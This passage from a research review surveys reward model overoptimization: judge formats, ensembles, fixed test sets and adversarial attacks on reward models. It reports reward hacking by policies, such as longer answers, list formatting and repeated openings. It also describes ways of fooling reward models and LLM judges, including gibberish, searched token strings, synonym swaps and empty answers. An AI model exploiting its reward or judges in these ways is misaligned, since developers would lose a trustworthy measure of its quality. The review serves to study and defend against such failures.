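A high gold rating may not mean the writing is good. When the policy and the answer-only judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the policy's best checkpoint shared the same opening line. A person who read twenty of the stories would notice this at once, but a judge that sees one pair at a time cannot detect it, because the repetition only appears across prompts.

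In seven of eight matched settings, policies reached a higher peak with answer-only judges than with reasoning judges, although reasoning judges are more accurate on fixed story pairs. To check this ranking, Raychev and colleagues used a second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, to compare 80 pairs of stories. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of them (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%), which is inconclusive. The check compared only judge formats, not judge sizes, so the evidence that larger judges lead to better stories comes entirely from the original gold judge.

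*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the opposite ranking. Its policies trained with 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judges, and a much larger model from another family, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold judge. With non-reasoning judges, the gold score collapsed while the training score kept rising. With reasoning judges, the gold score peaked higher and then fell less.

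The two studies may disagree because they differ in tasks and training methods. Raychev and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which is that their gold judge is itself answer-only and may share preferences with the answer-only judges. Whatever the reason, changing a judge's format or training can matter as much as doubling its size. Answer-only judges had an average peak advantage of 126 points, close to the gain from one doubling.

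### Larger reward models in practice

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compares conventional reward models at larger sizes. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward partly by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer lengths were much more stable. The largest reward model also led to the best style-corrected results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Accuracy on a maths competition was about 3% higher than with the smallest reward model, while results on code hardly changed.

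This resembles the finding about length in direct alignment, at ten times the scale. It suggests that larger reward models stop making at least one well-known mistake, rewarding length for its own sake. But that mistake is the easiest to notice, and stable lengths don't rule out subtler exploitation.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reward hacking, meaning exploitation of a faulty reward, became less frequent as models grew but persisted at every size. At 32 billion parameters, the rate was still 11.9% with clean data and the better of two reward designs. With the weaker design, the reward still pointed in the wrong direction on average at that size.

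### More parameters or more models

Instead of training one larger reward model, a developer can train several and combine their scores in an ensemble. Coste and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of the same pretrained model on identical data. The copies differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. The researchers compared three ways of combining the scores:

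- Mean: average the five scores.
- Worst case: take the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted: take the average and subtract a constant times the variance of the five scores.

The last two are conservative, because a low score from one member can pull the combined score down. With 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-12,500 sampling, all three rules improved the final gold score over a single reward model. The gain was about 30% with clean labels and about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The conservative rules showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean did with noisy labels.

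In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it, while a single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large.

Ensembles still helped when the reward models were larger. With noisy labels and best-of-12,500, answers chosen by uncertainty weighting beat those chosen by single reward models 61% of the time at 7 million parameters, 58% at 44 million and 74% at 1.3 billion. Coste and colleagues conclude that the gains from ensembles and from size are independent and can be combined. They also found that the 44-million-parameter reward model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did, which is another small piece of evidence against relying on validation loss.

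In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data to compare reward model ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared pretraining. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times. Separate pretraining worked better. For best-of-64 summaries at the largest size, the win rate over the starting policy was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble of five with shared pretraining and 90.0% for an ensemble of five with separate pretraining.

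Their results also allow a rough comparison between adding models and adding parameters. The ensembles in the table average the scores of separately pretrained members. The last two columns give the average score from the evaluator, a larger T5 reward model, after reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty.

| Reward model | Total parameters | Best-of-64 summaries: win rate | Best-of-32 assistant replies: win rate | Summaries after RL | Assistant replies after RL |
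| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five of 220 million | 1.1 billion | 72.1% | 75.2% | −0.82 | 1.22 |
| One of 770 million | 0.77 billion | 79.2% | 75.9% | 1.43 | 1.51 |
| Five of 770 million | 3.85 billion | 85.0% | 79.2% | 2.04 | 2.29 |
| One of 3 billion | 3 billion | 85.3% | 77.9% | 1.73 | 2.32 |

An ensemble of five reward models of the smallest size did worse than one 770-million-parameter model on every measure, despite having more parameters in total. The gap was largest for summaries after reinforcement learning. Five 770-million-parameter models, however, roughly matched a single 3-billion-parameter model and clearly beat it on summaries after reinforcement learning. An ensemble can therefore substitute for size, but only if its members are already reasonably good.

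Pretraining each ensemble member separately takes a lot of compute, and every ensemble has to run all its members on each answer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs less compute, a single 1.3-billion-parameter network with three output layers. It reached about the same gold reward as three full reward models.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

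Ensembles work because reward models that do equally well on ordinary comparisons can still make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this by using one reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries and others to score its picks. When a 3-billion-parameter model scored its own picks, they averaged 2.21 points higher than a single random summary. The gain was 89% as large when scored by models that shared its pretraining, and 76% as large when scored by models with separate pretraining. For the 220-million- and 770-million-parameter models, the gain was 80% and 74% as large when scored by models with separate pretraining.

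Between a fifth and a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the model that made the choice, and this share did not shrink with size. Ordinary selection on noise would produce this pattern, so it doesn't establish that the policy is finding adversarial inputs, though it slightly resembles adversarial vulnerability, which also depends on the quirks of a single network.

Averaging removes this part of the error and leaves the rest. Let member m overstate the true worth of an answer by b(x, y) + ε_m(x, y), where b is the error that all members share and ε_m is the member's own. With k members, the average overstates it by

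b(x, y) + (ε₁ + … + ε_k)/k

If the individual errors are independent, averaging five members cuts their typical size by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and adding more members cuts it further. The shared error b stays the same, so the best possible policy for the averaged reward still gives an answer extra weight of exp(b/β). Taking the lowest score doesn't remove b, because that score also contains it, and subtracting the variance doesn't help because the members agree on b. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this result, in which the optimized policy converges to the one that is best for the biased average as members with a common bias are added.

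Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors of this kind in all three of their tasks, using 770-million-parameter reward models:

- An assistant that trained for helpfulness wrote about half its answers as lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and labelers rejected these about as often as they preferred them.
- Summaries that trained on human preferences doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. People had only slightly preferred longer summaries and copying.
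- Summaries that trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors.

Policies trained against the ensemble showed these behaviors much as policies trained against its individual members did. The researchers' explanation is that members disagree usefully about borderline answers but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. This is a failure of coverage, as one would expect under distribution shift.

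This also helps explain why Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles than Coste and colleagues, whose gold reward was another model's score. Eisenstein's team saw more overoptimization when they replaced their T5 evaluator, trained on the same preference data as the reward models, with a separate model, PaLM 2. An evaluator that shares the ensemble's errors will give high scores to some of the same bad responses.

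Larger reward models may reduce shared errors that ensembles can't. The advantage of one 770-million-parameter model over five smaller ones suggests this, as does the weaker effect of length on larger models. But Eisenstein and colleagues examined the shared errors in detail at only one reward model size, so it is unclear which errors a larger model would correct.

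## Fixed test sets for reward models

Few developers have the compute to optimize a policy against every reward model they consider. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, needed over 500,000 model calls to measure overoptimization for a single reward model. The usual substitute is a fixed test set, in which every prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score, so random guessing scores 50%. The best-known test set is RewardBench, released in 2024 with 2,985 prompts, and the best reward models score above 95% on it.

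In vision research, a classifier's accuracy on an ordinary test set was a good predictor of its accuracy on new photographs. To be equally useful for reward models, test accuracy would have to predict both accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons and the quality of a policy optimized against the reward model.

### Accuracy on reworded comparisons

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered the RewardBench comparisons in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. There were three groups of changes:

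- Templates: for example, putting ten quotation marks around each text, adding a random web address, or inserting the better answer into the prompt with an instruction to ignore it.
- Imitations of everyday noise: paraphrases, typos, translation into Spanish and back, or conversion to speech and back.
- Changes for particular subjects: for example, adding the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the faulty one.

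Ten top-ranked reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters all lost accuracy when the test examples were changed, and some changes pushed accuracy below 50%. In RewardBench's maths problems, the final answer is always in a box in the right solution and under a heading in the wrong one. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so it had partly learned to recognize the box rather than the right solution.

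Larger and smaller models had similar drops. All ten started near the top of the leaderboard, so this comparison is fairer than one between weak and strong models. It shows no sign that size produces effective robustness (accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts). But the ten also differ in training data and design, differences that could mask a modest effect of size.

The ranking changed too. Of the seven conventional reward models, the one most accurate on the original test lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. Seven models with similar scores can easily change places even if original and new accuracy are linearly related across all reward models, so this may not be a real difference from ImageNetV2, where the order of the classifiers barely changed. A proper test of that relationship would include weak reward models as well.

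Nobody chose these changes by consulting a particular reward model, so the losses are a failure under distribution shift, although some of the shifts are hostile. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models Under Distribution Shift* (LeVine et al., 2023) had already found that reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and answers, and that they lose more on unfamiliar answers. This is a concern for optimization because it mostly changes the answers.

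Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. With s the score in the training data and y′ a paraphrase of answer y, the loss is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

where α sets the strength of the second term. The table compares this reward model with one that they trained in the standard way from the same starting model.

| Category | Standard: original test | Standard: altered test | Paraphrase-trained: original test | Paraphrase-trained: altered test |
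| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

In three of the four categories, the paraphrase-trained model did worse on the original test and better on the altered one. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers or selected answers for further training, the paraphrase-trained model's results won up to 59% of comparisons. The judge was Llama-3-70B, which had also written the paraphrases, so it may have favored a reward model trained on its own wording. Still, the change in training improved robustness without a change in model size, though ordinary accuracy fell.

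### How well accuracy predicts the optimized policy

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, by Wen, Lou and colleagues, measured the link between accuracy and optimization in a controlled setting. They trained ten 8-billion-parameter reward models on the same kind of data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Every model took a turn as the gold reward with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they calculated

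(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

where J is the average gold reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimized against the proxy, and π* is the policy optimized against the gold reward itself. A value of 1 means that the proxy was as good a target as the gold reward.

Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. That seems a little harsh for best-of-n, although these reward models had the same size and architecture and differed mainly in label noise, which should have made accuracy an unusually good predictor.

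They also worked out what to expect if a proxy were simply the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold reward over the policy's answers, then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

where π is the number 3.14…, and best-of-n achieves a fraction ρ of the gain that choosing by gold reward would bring. An accuracy of 75% gives ρ = 0.71 and an accuracy of 90% gives ρ = 0.95, for any n. Accuracy would then be all a developer needs to know.

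Real proxies did not match this prediction. Gold scores hardly fell under optimization when one model was the gold reward, but they fell for nearly every proxy when another model was, even though some of the accuracies were similar. Independent noise of this kind can't make the gold reward fall, so the proxies must have made larger or more systematic errors on the answers they scored highest.

The most informative comparisons for best-of-n were between middling and poor answers, while for PPO they were between very good and middling ones. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to how far each method moves the policy, since PPO spends more time among high-quality answers. The subject also mattered. Accuracy on code comparisons correlated at 0.72 with best-of-n results on code, but only at 0.24 with results on maths.

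### Building a more predictive test

Kim and colleagues asked how far a better test could close the gap. They used 14 public reward models and maths problems, where the gold reward is simply whether an answer is correct. They fitted the best-of-n law to the gold and proxy rewards as functions of √KL, up to best-of-1,024 (about 5.9 nats), and defined the degree of overoptimization as

γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the gold curve)

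A γ of zero means that the proxy tracked the gold reward throughout optimization. They then tried 16 ways of building a test set and, for each, calculated how much of the variation in γ the reward models' test scores explained. The table has results for one of their two policies.

| Right answers for each problem | Wrong answers for each problem | r² with γ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before preference training (RewardBench's design) | 0.03 |
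| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three restyled versions of one GPT-4o answer | 0.21 |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

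RewardBench's design explained almost nothing, partly because human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and the rewritten ones 407, so a reward model could often tell right answers from wrong ones by length or style. Using wrong answers from several models made the largest difference, probably because a policy under optimization also produces many kinds of mistakes.

In the tests with several wrong answers, a reward model gets credit only if it scores the right answer above all of them. This makes each problem a very small search for a wrong answer that scores too well. This stricter score, which is closer to a worst case, predicted best-of-n results better than an average over separate pairs did. With nine wrong answers, the r² was 0.94 for the stricter score and 0.85 for the average.

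It was a less reliable guide to PPO. One design with an r² of about 0.9 with γ had an r² of only 0.74 with PPO results, while another reached 0.83. Kim and colleagues warn that a benchmark tuned to predict γ as closely as possible itself becomes a case of Goodhart's law. They also lacked the resources to test larger reward models. Maths is an easy subject in one respect, because nobody disputes which answers are right.

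### Evidence from human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, replaced the gold model with human voters. They had nine reward models, with 7 to 340 billion parameters, each score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs that used the top-scoring answer as the preferred one and a randomly chosen answer as the rejected one. They then put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes.

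The accuracy in the table is the average over five benchmarks with checkable answers. The untrained policy's Arena score was 1178, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points.

| Reward model | Parameters | Accuracy | Arena score of the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athene-RM-70B | 70 billion | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 8 billion | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 7 billion | 60% | 1204 |
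| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 8 billion | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 8 billion | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27 billion | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 20 billion | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 340 billion | 61% | 1172 |

Size was a poor guide to performance among these nine reward models. The largest came last, and three of the four with more than 8 billion parameters produced policies no better than the untrained one. Within the InternLM2 family, the 7-billion-parameter model beat the 20-billion-parameter one by 31 points. These results suggest that training differences between finished reward models can easily outweigh a large difference in size. They don't refute the controlled experiments in which larger reward models did better, because these nine come from different developers and were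 trained on different data.

Accuracy on a separate set of human votes did better and was the strongest predictor of Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.77. When Frick and colleagues scored each reward model by its accuracy in its weaker categories instead of its average accuracy, the correlation rose to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. The improvement is small, and with only nine models it isn't firmly established, but it is consistent with the result of the stricter maths test.

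RewardBench scores, by contrast, correlated negatively with the Arena results among these top models. This may be partly because the researchers picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench. Within such a narrow range, small differences in score may mostly reflect how closely a developer had tuned for the test.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems. It uses new prompts collected from people instead of prompts from other benchmarks. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, and their scores correlate highly with results from both best-of-n and PPO. A fixed test can therefore be a useful guide, at least until developers start tuning for it.

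### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Sometimes accuracy fails as a predictor for a reason that has nothing to do with exploitation. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all of the policy's likely answers, the policy has little to learn from, even if the order is perfect. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

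V^(−1/3)

where V is the average variance of the scores over the starting policy's answers. A thousandfold fall in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models, after putting the rewards on the same scale. One was the gold reward, altered to keep the same ranking but shrink the gaps between most answers. After one pass through the prompts, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

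The negative figure is partly a product of the design, since the flattened model was built to be perfectly accurate but produce slow learning. It also describes only the start of training. With longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could fall. Razin and colleagues still expect accurate reward models to be harder to exploit. The size of the gaps between rewards doesn't matter for best-of-n, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

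Reward variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for training one policy can work poorly for another. A test of the reward model alone cannot detect this. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) further argues that reward errors affect training in different ways and are not always harmful, whereas accuracy penalizes them all.

### More accurate judges that train worse policies

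Raychev and colleagues' experiments on creative writing provide the clearest case of a more accurate judge training a worse policy. They saved a 4-billion-parameter generative reasoning judge at several points during its training and used the saved versions to train policies. The judge's accuracy on held-out story pairs rose steadily, from 59.7% before training to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy than the 300-step version.

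If the judge's errors were independent noise, the formula above would give correlations of 0.79 and 0.85, so the later version should have been about 7% better as a target. The two versions have the same size, starting model and training data, which rules out most other explanations. But this is a single comparison, and the preferences of the gold judge that rated the policies may have been closer to those of the earlier version.

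Long training produced a more extreme case. An untrained reasoning judge of the same size was about 60% accurate, and its policy reached a gold rating of 542 by step 460. The trained judge was more than 80% accurate, but its policy had fallen from 803 to 501 by then. The more accurate judge was much better for a short run but slightly worse for a long one.

Raychev and colleagues call this mismatch an evaluator–rewarder gap. It also appears between types of judge. Answer-only judges were less accurate, but the policies trained with them were better in seven of the eight matched settings, the exception being the smallest policy. In five of the eight, the 95% interval for the answer-only advantage was entirely above zero.

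One explanation for much of this gap is that the accuracy test uses stories written by people, while during optimization the judge compares stories written by the policy. A judge that fits human stories more closely may not be better on machine-written ones. Testing accuracy on policy-written stories from early and late in training would show how much of the gap is due to this shift, but the researchers could not reliably recover those figures from their records.

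### Whether size helps only by lowering ordinary error

Under Gao and colleagues' equal-loss hypothesis, a reward model's size matters only through its effect on validation loss. Evidence from fixed test sets counts against a broad version of this hypothesis, that any two reward models with equal scores on ordinary comparisons are equally robust. Training on paraphrases improved robustness while accuracy fell, proxies with similar accuracy led to different policies, and 50 more training steps made a judge more accurate but less useful.

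These projects don't rule out a narrower version of the claim, because none of them compared a small and a large reward model with the same validation loss. A reward model's loss can rise even as its accuracy improves, if it becomes more confident about the pairs it still ranks incorrectly. A drop in robustness that looks surprising given the accuracy might therefore have been visible in the loss.

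Developers face the same practical difficulty under either version. If a larger reward model scores better on a benchmark, that is decent evidence that light optimization against the model will go well, particularly if the benchmark uses varied, machine-written answers. The score is much weaker evidence of how the model will hold up late in a long reinforcement learning run, and the only dependable way to find out is to repeat the optimization.

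### Spread in the hidden states

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, propose a cause of poor robustness that lies in the training loss. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h(x, y), and multiplies it by a list of weights w to get the score. The difference between two scores is therefore

r(x, y) − r(x, z) = ‖w‖ · ‖h(x, y) − h(x, z)‖ · cos ψ

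where ψ is the angle between w and the difference of the hidden states. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as this difference grows, even for pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The length of w stayed close to its starting value of 1 in every model the researchers checked, so the hidden states had to move apart instead. As training went on, the typical distance between them grew, and so did its spread, with a long tail of very large values.

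The researchers argue that this spread in the lengths of the hidden states makes a reward model overconfident, so that some unfamiliar answers get extreme scores. Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = usual loss + λ · (average score in the batch)²

Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the usual loss, so the penalty doesn't reduce the model's ability to rank answers. In practice, the penalty also narrowed the spread of the hidden states.

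They tested reward models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four kinds of comparison, which combined familiar or new prompts with answers from the 17 language models that produced the training data or from four others. The penalty improved robustness on all four. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, it raised scores on hard comparisons by more than five points. A policy trained against the penalized model wrote answers 40% shorter, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbots, rose by 7%.

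The penalty's benefit doesn't prove that the spread was the cause, since penalizing extreme scores could help in other ways. But if Hong and colleagues are right, the same training loss also encourages a larger reward model's hidden states to move apart, so greater size alone may not prevent the spread. For their first reinforcement learning runs, they chose a 3-billion-parameter reward model because it had the best overall results both with and without the penalty, although they had also trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

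## Deliberate attacks on reward models

An attack, unlike a fixed test, uses the reward model's own scores to search for bad answers that it rates highly. Such searches have succeeded against reward models with up to 340 billion parameters. Few researchers have attacked several sizes of the same model, so it is less clear whether larger reward models make the search harder.

### Answers on which two reward models disagree

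A high score alone doesn't show that a reward model has failed, since the answer may deserve it. Bukharin and colleagues therefore used a second reward model as a rough check on quality. They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter language model to write answers that the target reward model scored high and the second scored low. The target's score for an answer had to exceed its average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Above that threshold, a low score from the second model counted for much more than a higher score from the target. When they weighted the two scores equally, the attack failed most of the time.

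Disagreement between reward models was informative only when it was large. Its correlation with the gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on the attack's answers. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is good for finding failures but would mostly add noise as a penalty in policy training. Coste and colleagues got useful results from a similar penalty, so whether it helps may depend on the setup.

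The first test used a synthetic gold reward from a 70-billion-parameter model, with 8-billion-parameter proxies as targets. For comparison, the researchers also used ordinary overoptimization as an attack, training a policy against the proxy for three times the length that gave the best results. An attack succeeded if it found a pair of answers that the proxy and the gold reward ranked in opposite orders. On new prompts, the targeted attack succeeded 100% of the time and overoptimization 7.6% of the time. Under a stricter rule that also required a very low gold score, the rates were 100% and 1.3%.

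They then attacked three leading public reward models. Four people judged 50 pairs of answers per method without knowing which method had produced which answer. The table shows the share of pairs in which these judges disagreed with the reward model's ranking.

| Reward model | Second reward model | Targeted attack | Ordinary overoptimization | Synonym swaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Nemotron 70B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
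| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | An in-house model | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Nemotron 70B | 79% | 18% | 18% |

Attack success falls as reward model size rises, but overoptimization shows no trend with size. The fall in success isn't a clean test of scaling, because the three reward models come from different families and were trained on different preference data, and the attack on the 70-billion-parameter model used a different second reward model. A second model that is good at detecting the target's errors strengthens the attack whatever the target's size. The gap between 83% and 79% is also smaller than the standard error of either figure.

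The large gap between the targeted attack and overoptimization matters for policy training because an ordinary policy gets no extra reward for bad answers. In the synthetic test, overoptimized policies often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The attack's high success rates show that bad answers with high scores exist and that a much smaller model can learn to write them, but not that ordinary training would produce them as often.

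Language models were less reliable than people at recognizing these failures. Human judges counted 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model as successful, while Llama 3 405B counted only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks also fool language model judges. If so, an experiment with a synthetic gold reward could miss the same failures.

Each targeted model had a different weakness. For example, the 27-billion-parameter model overrated answers that repeated the prompt, and the 340-billion-parameter model overrated answers without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly to or from the 27-billion-parameter model and not at all between the two Nemotron models.

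The weak transfer suggests that these failures are adversarial, but the attack's design makes transfer look weaker than it is. Two of the attacks used the 70-billion-parameter model as the second reward model, so the search selected answers that this model would score low. The lack of transfer from the 70-billion-parameter model to the 340-billion-parameter one is better evidence, because the 340-billion-parameter model was not used in that search.

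### Unusual answers and searched-for answers

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* reports a more extreme result. Its main target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. One version of the search attack found gibberish that this model scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt in 97.6% of cases. Another version succeeded in 100% of cases, and random token sequences in 0%. Against a second reward model of the same size, the two versions succeeded in 97.9% and 92.9% of cases, and random sequences in 1%.

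The random sequences are an important control because they are about as unlike a normal answer as text can be. The main target gave them an average score of −3.4, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers and 43.8 for the stronger attack, so being unusual was not enough to get a high score, and it took a search to find the failures. None of 800 random sequences succeeded, which suggests a true success rate below about 0.4%, so a modest test set of random strings would probably contain no failures.

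Bukharin and colleagues got similar results with more readable text in their synthetic test. Answers taken from other prompts never fooled the proxy, and neither did answers rewritten in styles such as Shakespearean English or biblical prose.

Ordinary distribution shift can still do harm with these controls in place. On reWordBench, paraphrases and format changes lowered accuracy without any search. But misranking two reasonable answers is a much milder failure than scoring gibberish above a good answer, which so far has mostly required a search. The gibberish search also had no KL penalty to keep it near normal text, and a policy can reach rarer answers the further it moves from its starting point.

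Ordinary policy training can also expose weaknesses that a fixed test misses. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the whole answer. Rewording ordinary maths solutions changed the scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. The researchers then trained a policy against a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family as one of them. The policy raised its average score on new problems from 0.25 to 0.64, but rewording its solutions lowered the score to 0.47, so about 43% of the gain came from wording. The fixed test used larger models, so the two results aren't perfectly comparable, but they suggest that a reward model whose scores barely change when ordinary solutions are reworded may still become sensitive to wording when a policy is optimized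 against it.

### Attacks on several sizes of one family

The closest thing to a clean size comparison comes from Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They attacked the 1-, 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models that learned from 26 million comparisons. Most of their attacks edit a rejected answer, step by step, until it scores higher than the preferred one. Each step tries 256 candidate edits, and the search stops after 512 steps. There are three kinds of edit:

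- random changes to characters and words
- token swaps chosen with the help of the reward model's gradients
- word swaps that another language model proposes as plausible in context

A fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the preferred answer and succeeds if the score rises at all.

The middle-sized model, with 3 billion parameters, was generally the most robust of the three. Attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often on larger models. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the largest is based on an earlier generation of Llama than the other two. Still, the 8-billion-parameter model should have been the most robust if robustness to search rose with size as smoothly as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

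Tiwari and colleagues found the opposite for process reward models. They searched for a string of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to competition problems. Against the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the string raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and it worked almost as well on problems the search hadn't used. Against the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the same search raised the average score only from 0.29 to 0.35.

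That is a large difference, but it comes from two models and eight solutions for each search. The search may also have been too weak for the larger model. When it could add only one token, the final score was 0.22, lower than with no added token, although the search was meant to increase it. Tamber and colleagues warn that small attack budgets can make a model look much more robust than it is. A stronger search might still have broken the 7-billion-parameter model, though perhaps with more computation.

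*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an older OpenAI paper, combined several model sizes with adversarial training. The researchers trained verifiers to tell correct solutions to school maths problems from incorrect ones, using nearly the same loss function as an ordinary reward model. A larger model, the prover, then learned to write convincing solutions, some correct and some deliberately wrong. In each new round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on a mixture that included the earlier provers' solutions. Larger verifiers stopped being exploitable after fewer rounds.

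This held only while the verifier was much smaller than the prover. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. The researchers couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If they are right, a developer who builds the policy and the reward model from the same base model may get less protection from the reward model's size than expected. The problems also have known answers, so the experiment did not test the hardest part of judging open-ended writing.

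Robustness to fixed attack inputs also does not improve steadily with model size. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that language models acting as judges often accept empty answers. In the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 32 and 72 billion parameters made this error more often than those with 7 and 14 billion.

No study yet seems to have repeated Bukharin and colleagues' attack on several sizes of one reward model family, with people or a much stronger model judging the answers. Existing attacks on multiple sizes within a family stop at 8 billion parameters, and most produce garbled text that a policy would be unlikely to write.

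Attacks may not need garbled text, however. Against a 3-billion-parameter reward model that Tamber and colleagues trained themselves, plausible word swaps needed an average of 49 steps to succeed, while random edits and gradient-guided swaps needed 94 to 98. The plausible swaps also produced much more readable text. The edited answers still contained some nonsense, so they are only weak evidence of what a search among fully fluent answers would find. Kindermans and Staats, by contrast, found far fewer failures when they confined their search to realistic images.

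### Adversarial training of reward models

Adversarial training, which worked best for classifiers, also helps reward models. Bukharin and colleagues did it in rounds:

1. Attack the current reward model and keep the answers that it scores highly and the second reward model scores unusually low.
2. Pair each of these with a reasonably good ordinary answer to the same prompt, and label the ordinary answer as preferred.
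3. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch.
4. Attack the new model.

After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked. A policy trained with the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained with an ordinary reward model. In the synthetic test, the highest gold reward rose only slightly, and most of the benefit was that the gold reward stayed high afterwards instead of falling. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a developer comparing the two reward models on that benchmark would have missed most of the improvement.

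Policies did worse when the reward model's training data included more than about 1,000 attacked examples. Bukharin and colleagues think the reward model overfitted to these examples because they were too alike. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times the 224 needed for ordinary training.

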